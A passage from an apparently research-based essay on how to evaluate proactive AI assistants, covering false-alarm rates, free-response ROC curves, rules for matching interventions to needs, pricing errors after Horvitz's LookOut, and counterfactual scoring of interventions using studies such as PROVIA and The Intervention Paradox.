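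Needs that last a long time cause another problem. A reminder about the contract from the earlier example would be welcome at any time from 10:30 to 11:30, which is 100 slices of 36 seconds. If the tester labels every slice as a need, an agent that gives one well-timed reminder gets one hit and 99 misses.

False alarms per hour, in the last column, don't depend on the slices. Tang and colleagues define the measure as the number of interventions without a need, divided by the hours of complete observation. Most people can also imagine five needless interruptions an hour more easily than a false-alarm rate of 0.05. But the measure has no upper limit and isn't a proportion, so a tester can't use it to calculate d′.

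Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone built a proactive agent. *A Brief History of Free-Response Receiver Operating Characteristic Paradigm Data Analysis* (Chakraborty, 2013) traces the term "free response" to Egan, who used it in 1961 for experiments in which people listened to two minutes of white noise at a time, with several brief, faint tones at random moments. The listeners didn't know how many tones there would be, and pressed a key whenever they thought they heard one. Radiologists do a similar task with locations instead of moments, marking as many suspicious regions on a scan as they see fit. Chakraborty explains that a mark counts as correct only if it is close enough to a real lesion, and any other mark is a false positive.

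The resulting graph, the free-response ROC curve, keeps the share of targets found on the vertical axis but puts the average number of false marks per image on the horizontal axis. It doesn't require a count of correct silences, which *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks-Based Automatic Breast Segmentation and Mass Detection in DCE-MRI* calls "meaningless" in this kind of task. For an agent, false alarms per hour can replace false marks per image. The cautious agent detects 80% of needs with 4.9 false alarms an hour, and the eager agent detects 95% with 19.6. *The potential of federated learning for self-configuring medical object detection* describes a common way to reduce the curve to a single number, which is to average the share of targets found at several fixed rates of false marks.

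### Matching interventions to needs

Without fixed trials, the tester needs a rule for matching interventions to needs. The rule must specify how far from the ideal moment an intervention may fall and how to handle overlapping windows and repeats.

YETI scored interventions using a five-second window around the moment the expert began to speak. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues chose a window because, as they note, nobody has measured the best moment to intervene. This was reasonable, but it makes the scores hard to interpret. The experts stepped in about once every 24 seconds. If the window extends five seconds in both directions, the windows cover at least about a third of the recording, and an assistant that spoke at random would land inside one about that often. YETI's precision was 42%, or 47% for a version that kept adjusting its threshold. Some of that may be luck, and a random baseline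 would show how much.

Other researchers set different tolerances. In *Building Egocentric Procedural AI Assistant*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) hold that an assistant that reports an error five seconds late is of little practical use. The main timing score in *ProactEgoMem* (2026), a benchmark of assistants with wearable cameras, allows 0.2 seconds because its human annotators disagreed with one another by roughly that much. Tang and colleagues persuasively object to any fixed tolerance that is unrelated to what the user would accept. A five-second delay is too long when someone is about to touch a hot pan, but it hardly matters for a reminder about a contract due at noon. Disagreement between annotators shows how precisely people can place a moment, not how long help stays useful.

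When windows overlap, the score can depend on which message is paired with which event. Suppose the contract reminder is welcome from 10:30 to 11:30 and a warning about two clashing meetings from 11:00 to 11:45, and the agent speaks at 11:10 and 11:40. Pairing the 11:10 message with the meetings leaves the 11:40 message unmatched and the contract as a miss. Tang and colleagues prescribe the one-to-one pairing with the most matches and, if several tie, the smallest total timing error. In this example, that rule pairs the 11:10 message with the contract and the 11:40 message with the meetings, for two hits.

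But if the 11:10 message was about the meetings and the 11:40 one repeated it, the agent never mentioned the contract, yet pairing by time alone still gives it credit for doing so. *ProactEgoMem* guards against this by having a language model judge whether the content matches before allowing a pair. It then chooses the pairing that best combines similar content with a small time difference.

Benchmarks differ most in how they score repeated alerts. One-to-one matching, for example, counts the three timely alerts about one contract as a hit and two false alarms. *MemoProAgent* (2026), a benchmark of assistants that draw on memories of the user, reports two scores. The agent in this example passes on "hit", which ignores extra alerts, but fails on the main score, "perfect", which requires exactly one intervention, because it interrupted the user twice unnecessarily.

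These choices can affect scores more than real differences between agents do. If the cautious agent followed each of its 16 hits with two reminders, one-to-one matching would add 32 false alarms to the existing 49, and precision would drop from 25% to 16%. A rule that ignores repeats would leave it at 25%. Neither seems quite right, because a second reminder sometimes gets the contract signed. Testers could instead report repeats in a separate column.

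For the pairs that remain, the signed timing error shows whether the agent tends to be early or late. It covers only the needs that the agent caught, so an agent that notices only the five most obvious needs of the day may look more punctual than one that catches all 20. Widening the window also turns some late alerts into hits, which raises the hit rate but makes the average error worse. The error is therefore informative only alongside the window and the hit rate. Lateness seems to be a common fault, at least on video. *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention* (2026), a test of video assistants, found substantial delays in current models, even apart from how often they responded.

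### PROVIA's false-alarm budgets

*PROVIA* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most careful application of these ideas so far. The PROVIA system monitors video from a head-mounted camera and raises an alarm when the wearer makes a mistake in a task such as cooking or assembling something.

Wen and colleagues first showed that the existing test was broken. It cut every recording at the first mistake and counted the last segment a system reported as its prediction of the mistake. Because every recording ended in a mistake, a system could score well without detecting anything. They wrote a rule that reports two events at fixed times without using the video, and it got a perfect F1 of 1.0 on both standard benchmarks. A published method that used the video had scored 0.54 and 0.47.

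Their replacement uses complete recordings, including those without mistakes, and proceeds as follows:

1. They set a budget of 0.1, 0.5 or 1 false alarm per minute of correct work.
2. On a separate set of recordings, they find the threshold that catches the most mistakes within the budget.
3. They freeze the threshold, run the system on the test recordings and report the share of mistakes it catches. Each mistake counts once.
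4. They put three controls through the same procedure. The controls never see the video, and go only by the time elapsed, the number of steps so far, or how often people made mistakes at that point in the training recordings.

The three budgets in effect correspond to three points on a free-response ROC curve. The table shows the share of mistakes caught on two of the datasets, CaptainCook4D (cooking) and HoloAssist (which YETI used), with the budgets converted to hours.

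| False-alarm budget | 6 per hour | 30 per hour | 60 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking: PROVIA | 15.4% | 60.0% | 83.9% |
| Cooking: best control without video | 10.2% | 53.2% | 82.6% |
| HoloAssist: PROVIA | 3.4% | 12.4% | 21.0% |
| HoloAssist: best control without video | 1.8% | 5.8% | 13.9% |

The 83.9% result looks excellent only if the controls are ignored. Nearly a third of the cooking steps were mistakes, and a step ended about every 43 seconds, so a system allowed one false alarm a minute can object to most steps and stay within that limit. On cooking, PROVIA clearly beat both the controls and the other video systems only at the strictest false-alarm budget. On HoloAssist, where about 5% of steps were mistakes, it led at every budget but caught few of the mistakes. On a third dataset, with only 17 mistakes in the test recordings, no system beat all the controls.

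Even the strictest of these budgets allows six false alarms an hour, slightly more than the invented agent's 4.9, which seemed excessive for an office worker. At that limit, PROVIA missed about 85% of cooking mistakes and 97% of the mistakes in HoloAssist. Detecting errors from video alone is hard, and an agent that reads email has clearer evidence. Still, readers need to know a proactive agent's false alarm rate to interpret a high recall figure.

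These figures also depend on the rule for matching alarms to mistakes. Wen and colleagues count an alarm as catching a mistake even if it comes at the system's next decision after the time they assigned to that step. Without that allowance, PROVIA's recall on cooking at the strictest budget falls from 15.4% to 9.4%. Repeated alarms during the same mistake are not penalized, because only alarms during correct steps count as false.

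Their treatment of delay is more useful than a fixed tolerance. At the middle budget, PROVIA's typical alarm on the cooking videos came 9.3 seconds after the mistake ended, well beyond Li and colleagues' limit. Yet of the mistakes it caught, it caught 82% before the next step began, when the cook could presumably still fix them. The start of the next step is a deadline that comes from the task, so it is closer to a real acceptable window.

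### Labels and costs

Every number in this section depends on the reference labels being correct. When needs are rare, a few wrong labels have a large effect on these numbers. Suppose the labeller of the invented day overlooked 10 needs among the 980 moments labelled quiet, and the cautious agent caught 8 of them. The test would count those 8 as false alarms. Correcting the labels would raise the agent's precision from 25% to 37%, although the labeller was wrong about only 1% of the day's moments.

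Better labelling can't entirely remove the problem, because reasonable people may disagree about where need begins. Dong and colleagues computed their answer key with a rule that using a tool is right only if it leaves things closer to normal. Under this rule, it is wrong to use a humidifier that would turn a slightly dry room slightly damp, because the room ends up no closer to normal. The models approved of such actions about as often as they approved of helpful ones. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their questions can't settle whether the models' boundary or the rule's was wrong. The same ambiguity will arise with interruptions, where the label depends on who supplies it.

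Detection scores also don't measure how serious an error is. Switching from the cautious agent to the eager one catches three more needs and adds 147 false alarms, or 49 for each additional need. The ROC curve shows that this trade is available, but whether to accept it depends on whether the three needs were lost clients or overdue library books. Someone has to decide how much each kind of error matters before the best criterion can be determined. The scores also treat all needs alike, so an agent that catches the library books and misses the clients can have the same d′ as one that does the opposite.

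Supporters of detection scores can answer that this is partly a strength, because some agents can be compared without weighing false alarms against missed needs. The cautious agent catches as many needs as the undiscerning one with a quarter of the false alarms. If the needs are equally important, anyone who dislikes needless interruptions should prefer the cautious agent, no matter how much they dislike them. More generally, when one agent's ROC curve lies above another's everywhere, that agent can catch a larger share of needs at the same false-alarm rate. But the cautious and eager agents are on the same curve, so choosing between them means deciding how many extra false alarms to accept for each additional need caught.

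## The case for pricing each error

Some researchers would assign every error a loss in a common unit, such as minutes or dollars, to make explicit how many false alarms an extra hit is worth. An agent should then intervene only if the expected benefit of helping exceeds the expected loss from interrupting, and a tester should add up the losses from the agent's errors.

Horvitz developed the rule at Microsoft for software that shares control of a task with its user, and published it in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). *When Should the Agent Speak?* (An, 2026) builds a survey of always-on assistants around the rule and finds two bodies of work that rarely cite each other. From 1999 to 2017, researchers on interruptibility (how costly it is to disturb someone at a given moment) defined the cost of an interruption rigorously, but their software could do little after interrupting.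 Since 2024, researchers have had capable agents but have reintroduced only parts of that cost, such as a penalty for false alarms or a measure of cognitive load.

### The threshold for acting

Horvitz's example was LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's Outlook email program. Whenever the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something because of it. It could then open the calendar and fill in a draft appointment, or leave the user alone. Horvitz gave a value to each of the four possible outcomes, which correspond to a hit, a miss, a false alarm and a correct silence. Only two differences between those values affect the choice:

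- B, the benefit of needed help, is the value of a hit minus the value of a miss.
- C, the cost of a needless interruption, is the value of a correct silence minus the value of a false alarm.

If p is the probability of a need, then acting instead of staying silent gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. Acting pays on average when pB > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

p > C ÷ (B + C)

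If B equals C, the agent should act when the person is more likely than not to need help. If B is ten times C, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%, so the agent should often speak up even though the person probably doesn't need help. Horvitz notes that the threshold shifts with circumstances. It rises when someone is concentrating hard, because an unwanted interruption does more harm, and falls when they are in a hurry, because they lose more by going without help.

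An agent that follows this rule needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that the user should need help in about 9% of the moments it rates at 9%. Calibration is hard to guarantee. Horvitz's team first trained LookOut on about 500 messages that called for the calendar and 500 that didn't. If fewer than half the messages in a real inbox concern meetings, LookOut's probabilities will be too high unless someone corrects them, and it will interrupt too often even if it weights each error correctly.

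*PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the opposite failure is also possible. Its agent estimates the probability that the user needs help and the probability that they would accept it. It then compares the probability of acceptance with a threshold that depends on the penalties for each kind of error and on the probability of need. On Qwen3-8B, a small open model, before any calibration, a threshold calculated from the penalties alone caught only 38.5% of the moments when help was wanted, with 60% precision, while a fixed threshold of 50% caught 92.4%, with 72% precision. After training and calibration, the full method caught 98.9%, with 77% precision.

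A tester who sets a penalty for each type of error can calculate the total without knowing what the agent believed at the time, because the total depends on how often each error happened.

### When to ask first

LookOut could also ask the user whether they wanted help. Horvitz reasons that a needless question usually does less harm than a needless action, but that asking before a wanted action is usually a little worse than just taking it. Suppose an agent could send an invoice its owner may have forgotten. Sending it saves the owner 10 minutes if they had forgotten, but if the invoice had already gone out, the owner spends 10 minutes apologizing. Asking takes one minute of the owner's time either way.

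| | Invoice forgotten | Invoice already sent | Average, in minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask first | +9 | −1 | 10p − 1 |
| Send it | +10 | −10 | 20p − 10 |

Below a probability of 10%, silence does best on average. Between 10% and 90% the agent should ask, and above 90% it should send the invoice. If it couldn't ask, it should switch from silence to sending at 50%. The range in which it should ask narrows as questions take more time. At three minutes per question the range runs from 30% to 70%, and at five minutes it disappears.

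Tang and colleagues add that a question has no value as information if the answer couldn't change what the agent believes, is allowed to do or does next. *Value of Information* (Dong et al., 2026) tests a method that asks only when the expected gain from the answer exceeds the mental effort the question demands of the user. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned baselines across four kinds of task, including a guessing game, medical diagnosis and flight booking, with gains of up to 1.36 points of utility where questions demanded a lot of effort. The agent already has a goal in these tasks, so the results support weighing gain against effort when deciding whether to ask more than they support any claim about starting unprompted.

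Testers should set a separate penalty for questions. In the invoice example, a test that counted a needless question as an ordinary false alarm would penalize the agent 10 minutes for a question that took one minute of its owner's time.

### Prices for the invented day

In the invented working day, the cautious agent made 4 misses and 49 false alarms. If every error carries a penalty of one unit, its total penalty is 53. An agent that always stays silent has a total of 20, so it scores better than the cautious agent, as it did on accuracy.

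But a forgotten client usually matters more than an unwanted notification. If a miss is as bad as k false alarms, the cautious agent's 4 misses and 49 false alarms give a daily total of 4k + 49, while permanent silence, with 20 misses, gives 20k. The two totals are equal when k = 49 ÷ 16, or about 3. When k is 10, the agent's total is 89 and the total for silence is 200.

Prices also determine the best criterion. An agent should act when the odds of a need, p ÷ (1 − p), exceed C ÷ B. Those odds depend on how common needs are and on how strong the evidence is. If the two bell curves of evidence have equal widths, the criterion with the lowest total cost is

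c = ln[(quiet moments ÷ needs) × (C ÷ B)] ÷ d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula gives a stricter criterion when needs are rare or interruptions are costly. On the invented day there are 49 quiet moments for each need, so at ten to one the bracket is 49 ÷ 10 = 4.9, and c = 1.59 ÷ 2.49, or about 0.64. The cautious agent's criterion was 0.40. If it moved to 0.64, it would miss five or six needs and raise about 29 false alarms, and its cost would drop from 89 to about 84.

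| Price of a miss, in false alarms | Always silent | Cautious agent | Eager agent | Cautious agent with the best criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 53 | 197 | 15 |
| 3 | 60 | 61 | 199 | 36 |
| 10 | 200 | 89 | 206 | 84 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 449 | 296 | 292 |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the cautious agent scores worse than one that always stays silent, but only because its threshold for acting doesn't suit that weighting. The eager agent, which seemed intolerable, is close to ideal if a miss is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm.

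### The value of waiting

The one-step threshold treats each moment as the agent's only chance to act. But silence leaves later chances open, so a probable need doesn't by itself justify acting now. Tang and colleagues express this with a quantity they call the intervention advantage:

Δ = max Q(a) − Q(silence)

Here Q(a) is the expected value of taking action a now and choosing well from then on, and "max" selects the best permitted intervention. Q(silence) includes the value of anything the agent might still do later. The agent should intervene only when Δ is above zero.

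The two rules can disagree in the contract example, where the owner is in a meeting until 10:30 and the client needs the contract by noon. At 10:05 the agent estimates a 60% chance that the owner will need a reminder. Suppose a needed reminder is worth 10 and a needless one is worth −4. The one-step threshold is 4 ÷ 14, or 29%, so under that rule the agent should speak. Speaking now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 4 = 4.4 on average. By 10:40 the agent will be able to see whether the owner has opened the contract. If that shows for certain whether a reminder is needed, and a needed reminder is still worth 10, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. Δ is therefore 4.4 − 6 = −1.6, and the agent should stay silent for now. It should speak at once if there is more than about a 27% chance that it couldn't reach the owner later.

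The right decision also depends on what the agent has to offer. Tang and colleagues point out that a poor suggestion or a risky action lowers the advantage of acting, even when the need is just as likely. They conclude that a fixed threshold on the probability of need isn't generally the best rule.

Horvitz recorded how long people spent on a message before they opened the calendar themselves. They took longer with longer messages, so he made LookOut wait longer before offering help with those. *Balancing Awareness and Interruption* (Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani, 2005) tested a related method for notifications, "bounded deferral", which accepts a limited delay in return for less disruption. More recently, Bui and Evangelopoulos cite a two-month trial in which a coding assistant used feedback to delay its suggestions. Programmers accepted 18.6% of them, up from 4.9%. Better timing probably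 helped, but the acceptance rate can also rise when an assistant drops its weaker suggestions.

A test can credit waiting only if it runs long enough for the agent to use its later chances. *See, Foresee, Act* (2026), which studies assistants for shops, has the system forecast the consequences of "Hold", meaning silence, before choosing among five interventions. That makes silence a real option, but the evaluation covers one decision at a time and doesn't follow what happens afterward. A longer test should penalize a miss once, when the acceptable window for acting closes, rather than at every silent moment within it.

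### How researchers have priced interruptions

Interruptibility researchers tried to measure C directly. Horvitz and Apacible, in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (2003), asked people how many dollars they would pay to avoid being disturbed. A phone call could have a different price from a silent alert, and each price could depend on what the person was doing. Software can't observe a person's state of mind, so it estimates the probability of each state and averages the prices:

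expected cost of interruption = sum over states of (probability of the state × price in that state)

To estimate the cost of interrupting someone, Horvitz and Apacible filmed two people in their offices for five hours each while software logged their computer activity, calendar, nearby conversation and head position. The participants then watched the videos and marked each stretch as low, medium or high cost. A model trained on these labels identified the right level in 73% of test cases for the first person and 64% for the second. Always guessing each person's most common level would have been right 53% and 37% of the time.

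These accuracies are probably optimistic. The cases were two-second slices, and Horvitz and Apacible picked the test slices at random, so most had nearly identical neighbours in the training data. Each person's model did worse than guessing when tested on the other person. The first person's model was right only 28% of the time for the second person, and the second person's model was right 32% of the time for the first. A model trained on three people together reached 55% and 66%, which suggests that people share some signs of being busy.

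Labelling hours of video is tedious, so in *BusyBody* (2004), Horvitz, Koch and Apacible instead used a small pop-up window to ask participants at intervals whether they were "busy" or "not busy". After several weeks, models for four participants predicted their answers with 70% to 87% accuracy. Whether that is good depends on how often each person was busy. One participant priced an interruption at one dollar when busy and nothing when free, so a 70% chance of being busy gave an expected cost of 70 cents. A basic problem with this method is that it has to interrupt people to collect its data, and the participants found the prompts somewhat annoying.

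A tester can also measure errors by the time they waste. Bui and Evangelopoulos cite findings that programmers need 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes during work on architecture or security. If each of the cautious agent's 49 false alarms took even 10 minutes to recover from, they would use up more than eight hours of the 10-hour day. A notification that its owner can dismiss at a glance presumably wastes much less time, so a tester shouldn't use the same figure for every kind of interruption.

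### An's benchmark

An argues that better testing has to come before better agents. Mobile health researchers can randomly vary whether an app intervenes at a given moment, then check an accepted measure of the person's behaviour soon afterwards. General-purpose assistants have no such accepted measure, so developers have no agreed target to train them on.

In response, An designs a benchmark for the timing of interventions in open-ended settings, with an explicit cost term. To check the scoring, An ran the metrics automatically on 131.5 hours of seeded labels and found that they could distinguish a set of reference policies, which are agents included for comparison. A benchmark should pass this check before anyone relies on it. But the check can't establish that the cost term reflects what interruptions cost real people, or that the labels mark the moments when people would want help. Establishing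 either requires measurements from users, like the ones Horvitz and Apacible collected.

An explicit cost is still an improvement on common practice. *ProAgentBench* (2026), for example, treats precision as a measure of interruption cost and recall as a measure of how many needs the agent covers. Neither number determines how much precision a user should give up for more recall. Combining them into F1 doesn't help, because F1 counts a miss and a false alarm equally, even if users don't. Product developers seem to be no further ahead. Bui and Evangelopoulos found no meaningful estimate of interruption cost in the public documentation for five deployed coding agents.

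### Who sets the prices, and for which hour

Horvitz's LookOut came with default values for how bad each error is, but users could change them or set the thresholds for asking and acting directly. Many people will never change such settings, so in practice the developer's defaults matter most. Even if a developer never states how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, the agent's criterion implies a ratio. By the formula for the best criterion, the cautious agent's criterion is right if a miss is about 18 times as bad as a false alarm, and the eager agent's is right if a miss is about 133 times as bad.

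Developers may also have reasons to set C too low. A company that earns money when people use its agent, or buy something through it, benefits from some interruptions that the user would pay to avoid, so testers should get prices from users rather than from the agent's settings. Dollar prices are reasonable within one person's day, but averaging them across people needs care because a rich user can offer more to avoid the same annoyance. Minutes are fairer in this respect, though they leave out stress.

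The price of an error can also change during the day. The BusyBody participant who set a price of one dollar when busy and nothing when free would lose $10 to an agent that raised 49 false alarms, 10 of them at busy moments. They would lose $20 to an agent that raised only 20, all at busy moments. A test with a constant price would wrongly rank the second agent higher because it raised fewer false alarms. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own method, which keeps prices fixed even though a miss matters more near a deadline and a false alarm matters less when the user is visibly stuck.

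Testers can deal with this by recording a penalty for an error at each moment and adding up the penalties. This takes more work, and it still assumes that each error does the same harm regardless of how many came before it, which may not be true. An owner who tolerates the third false alarm of the day may mute the agent at the thirtieth, and would then miss every later alert, including the ones they needed.

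### Annoyance and serious harm

A single total lets small benefits offset a grave error. If the tester counts a payment to the wrong account as equal to 1,000 false alarms, an agent can make up for one wrong payment by sparing people 1,000 unwanted notifications. Many people would reject that exchange, particularly if one person suffers the wrong payment and others are spared the notifications. Tang and colleagues treat permission as a limit that no benefit can outweigh, and they exclude actions with too high a chance of severe loss before they compare values. Fu and colleagues say that agents like theirs need hard safety rules so that a calculation of costs doesn't suppress a critical security warning.

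Serious harms are also too rare for a short test to estimate their rate reliably. Even if a test of 1,000 moments records no wrong payments, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. If each wrong payment counts as much as 1,000 false alarms, wrong payments at that rate would count as much as about 3,000 false alarms a day, compared with 89 for all the errors that the test recorded.

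Andrist, Bohus and colleagues (2026), in *Great! The Next Step Is*, chose measures that partly avoid this problem. They tested models on recordings of people doing physical tasks, such as making a notebook with a binding machine, to see whether an assistant could give the next instruction as soon as a step was complete. They measured the benefit as a share of the maximum possible time saving. They strictly penalized instructions that came too early, because these can lead the person into an error whose consequences are hard to predict. They point out that one wrong prediction among hundreds of video frames barely affects average accuracy but can ruin the interaction.

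If a tester reports the number of severe errors separately from the total price, the results no longer give a single ranking, which is the main attraction of prices. That seems acceptable for severe harms. Prices still work well for comparing errors of a similar size, such as an unwanted notification and a missed reminder that would have saved ten minutes.

### Reporting a range of prices

Supporters of pricing can address much of the disagreement over exact values by reporting results for a range of them. On the invented day, the cautious agent does better than permanent silence if one miss is worse than about 3 false alarms, and better than the eager agent if one miss is less bad than 49 false alarms. An owner who is confident that a miss falls between those limits can choose the cautious agent without settling on an exact number.

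Fu and colleagues reduce such a range to a single score. They vary the penalty for a miss, plot the agent's net benefit over permanent silence against its false-alarm rate, and measure the area under the curve. Their calibrated model scored 88.5 out of 100 and the uncalibrated one 86.4. The score is handy for comparing versions of a system, but it averages over a range of penalties that no single user applies. Two agents could have the same area even if one does better when misses matter little and the other when they matter a lot. The penalties at which one agent overtakes the other are more useful to someone choosing between them.

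If a tester varies one price for all 20 needs, a lost client still counts the same as an overdue library book. The tester can instead sort the needs into a few classes before the test, ask users roughly how many false alarms they would accept to catch one need in each class, and vary those prices separately.

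## The case for measuring what the intervention changed

Weighting errors by their severity still assumes that a hit helps and a miss hurts. But the owner may have been about to sign the contract anyway, so a well-timed reminder changed nothing. Or the reminder may have sent them to an old draft, which they then signed. On the causal view, an intervention is good if things go better than they would have without it, and a test should measure that difference directly.

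For a decision opportunity at time t, the counterfactual score is

score(t) = outcome if the agent acts at t − outcome if it stays silent at t

The outcome can be anything the tester can measure later, such as whether the client got the contract by noon, or a total in minutes or dollars that includes any lost to the interruption. The two branches are identical up to t. After t the agent makes its own choices in both, so the silent branch includes any reminder it would have given later. A positive score means acting was better and is the amount an agent lost by staying silent, while a negative score means silence was better. Tang and colleagues define the intervention advantage as the expected value of this difference between the branches for the best action available to the agent.

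### Removing, inserting and rerunning

To score an intervention that seems spurious, the tester restores the situation from just before it and reruns the rest of the day without it. If the owner ends up in the same position, the intervention did no harm beyond the interruption itself. Some apparent false alarms may turn out to have helped.

To score a miss, the tester inserts a reference intervention (the message or action a competent helper would have supplied) and reruns the scenario from that point. If the contract reaches the client by noon with or without the intervention, the agent's silence did no damage.

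An agent can stay silent at many moments during a single need, and a reminder inserted at any of them might save the same contract. The tester should count that loss once rather than add up a score for each moment. The tester should also choose when to insert the reminder before running any tests, because the best result from many reruns would be partly due to luck.

Suppose we could rerun the invented working day without the agent, and found that 7 of the 20 needs would have ended badly. The other 13 would have ended well because the owner remembered, or because someone else stepped in. With the cautious agent running, the 20 needs end as follows:

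| | Ends well with the agent | Ends badly with the agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have ended well without it | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Would have ended badly without it | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Total | 15 | 5 | 20 |

Of the agent's 16 hits, 6 prevented a bad ending, 6 made no difference, and 4 caused a bad ending, perhaps by attaching an outdated contract or prompting a hasty reply. The net gain was therefore 2. Only 1 of its 4 misses ended badly, so a test that penalized every miss in full would overstate the harm from silence. For simplicity, the example assumes that the 49 false alarms waste the owner's attention but don't affect how any need ends.

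A more reserved agent might make 8 hits, prevent 5 bad endings and cause none. Its hit rate would be 40% instead of 80%, but its net gain would be 5 instead of 2.

### Accurate warnings that make things worse

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) found in *The Intervention Paradox* that real systems can detect failures well and still do harm by intervening. They trained a small language model as a critic that watches another agent work and predicts at each step whether the agent will fail its task. The critic's area under the ROC curve was 0.94 on tasks it hadn't seen. In most of the experiments, the system intervened when the critic's estimated chance of failure exceeded 60%, up to three times per task. It either undid the last action and let the agent try again, or let the action stand and added a warning.

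Vasudev and colleagues ran each agent with and without the critic and sorted the tasks into a two-by-two table like the one above. A task that failed without the critic and succeeded with it is a recovery. One that succeeded without the critic and failed with it is a disruption. Three rates follow:

- p, the failure rate without intervention
- r, the recovery rate: recoveries ÷ tasks that failed without intervention
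- d, the disruption rate: disruptions ÷ tasks that succeeded without intervention

The change in the success rate is then

change = p·r − (1 − p)·d

Intervening helps only when p > d ÷ (r + d), which is when the gain, pr, exceeds the loss, (1 − p)d. On the invented day, p = 7/20, r = 6/7 and d = 4/13, so the gain is 0.30 and the loss is 0.20. The net gain is 0.10, or 2 of the 20 needs.

The next table shows success rates in percent without the critic, followed by the range across four versions of the intervention. HotPotQA contains questions that require combining several facts, GAIA contains general assistant tasks, and ALFWorld contains simulated household chores.

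| | Qwen-3-8B | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 57 → 50–55 | 70 → 67–70 | 64 → 35–38 |
| GAIA | 19 → 9–14 | 34 → 23–31 | 47 → 12–17 |
| ALFWorld | 5.8 → 6.9–8.6 | 14.7 → 13.4–15.8 | 16.1 → 15.3–16.6 |

With MiniMax-M2.1 on HotPotQA, even the least harmful version lost about 26 points. The best result was a gain of 2.8 points with Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld (p = 0.014). That is below the roughly four points the experiment could reliably detect, and Vasudev and colleagues treat it as evidence of the effect's direction, not its size.

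Most of the harm came from interrupting agents that already had the answer. One question asked for a Cantonese slang term that can mean "ghost man" and also refers to Westerners. Qwen-3-8B immediately answered correctly, but after three interventions it gave the answer in Chinese characters instead of the English term, and failed. MiniMax-M2.1 used up its allowed steps without giving an answer in 3.3% of HotPotQA runs without the critic and 46.1% with it.

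Qwen-3-8B scored 57% on HotPotQA without intervention, 51% with the critic, and 49% when the system intervened equally often at random. Even a perfect critic, intervening only in runs that were going to fail, would have added just 4 to 8 points across the three models.

### Counts and rates on ALFWorld

Before the full ALFWorld test, Vasudev and colleagues ran a pilot with Qwen-3-8B on 50 tasks. They estimated p = 0.89, r = 0.12 and d = 0.56, so the threshold was 0.56 ÷ 0.68, or about 82%. The failure rate was above it, and the formula predicts a gain:

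0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.107 − 0.062 = 0.045

The pilot's measured gain was 4.7 points. The rates are consistent with 150 runs (50 tasks with three random seeds each), of which 134 failed and 16 succeeded without the critic. With the critic, 16 of the failures became successes and 9 of the successes became failures, for a net gain of 7 runs.

The disruption rate was almost five times the recovery rate, yet recoveries outnumbered disruptions because there were so many more failures to recover from than successes to disrupt. Vasudev and colleagues don't clearly separate rates from counts. They write that d/r was below 1 wherever intervention helped on ALFWorld, but in the pilot this was true only of the counts. They also advise against intervening during a run whenever d/r exceeds 1. If d/r is calculated from the rates, that advice would have ruled out the intervention in their own successful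 pilot.

A 50-task pilot also leaves a lot of uncertainty. The estimate of d is based on 16 successful runs. If r were 0.07, about the lowest value consistent with the pilot's results, the threshold would rise to 89% and the predicted gain would disappear.

There are two other reasons to treat the recovery and disruption rates cautiously. First, for HotPotQA and GAIA combined, Vasudev and colleagues list 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions for MiniMax-M2.1, which would mean almost no net loss. The success rates show a large net loss, and they are better evidence because they don't depend on matching runs. Second, an agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next without any intervention. These chance differences raise both r and d, so they tend to cancel out in the overall change, but they distort the threshold.

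The critic in these experiments corrected another AI agent, so the numbers don't carry over to agents that interrupt people, but the formula still applies. When people mostly manage on their own, even a low rate of harmful interruptions can outweigh the benefits. Suppose that only 2% of the situations in which an agent speaks would otherwise end badly, and that it rescues 80% of those. It will do more harm than good if it spoils more than about 1.6% of the situations that would otherwise have gone well.

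### What a recording leaves out

Counting the alerts in a recording that came before a bad outcome does not measure how many harms those alerts would have prevented. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020) examined this practice in hospitals, where software raises an alert when a patient seems likely to deteriorate, in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*. When a model makes one prediction per patient, acting on its alerts can prevent at most as many bad outcomes as there are correct alerts. But two models with the same number of correct alerts can differ greatly in value, because one may flag patients whom treatment can still save while the other flags patients who are already beyond help.

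Schuler and colleagues used a simulation to show how large the gap can be. Each simulated patient was a point moving along a line under random forces, and a bad outcome meant drifting too far to the right. The intervention was a push to the left, which came too late if the point was already moving fast. They first counted alerts, at most one per patient, on recorded data in which nobody intervened. They then simulated a trial with 1,000 patients at each alert threshold.

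| Risk at which the alert fires | Alerts on recorded data | Alerts followed by a bad outcome | Bad outcomes prevented in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 908 | 702 | 606 |
| 40% | 435 | 348 | 74 |
| 60% | 136 | 98 | 0 |
| 80% | 21 | 13 | 27 |

Schuler and colleagues report that the recorded set has 500 patients, but the 908 alerts were limited to one per patient, so the counts probably come from 1,000 patients. The bottom two rows are mostly noise. The trial's strictest model raised only 24 alerts, which can't have prevented 27 outcomes.

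The top two rows show a real difference. Precision on the recorded data was 77% at the 20% threshold and 80% at the 40% threshold, so the stricter model looks slightly better. But in the trial it prevented only about an eighth as many bad outcomes as the model with the 20% threshold, probably because the push no longer worked by the time the evidence was strong enough. Raising an agent's criterion for acting can likewise delay a deadline reminder until it is too late to help.

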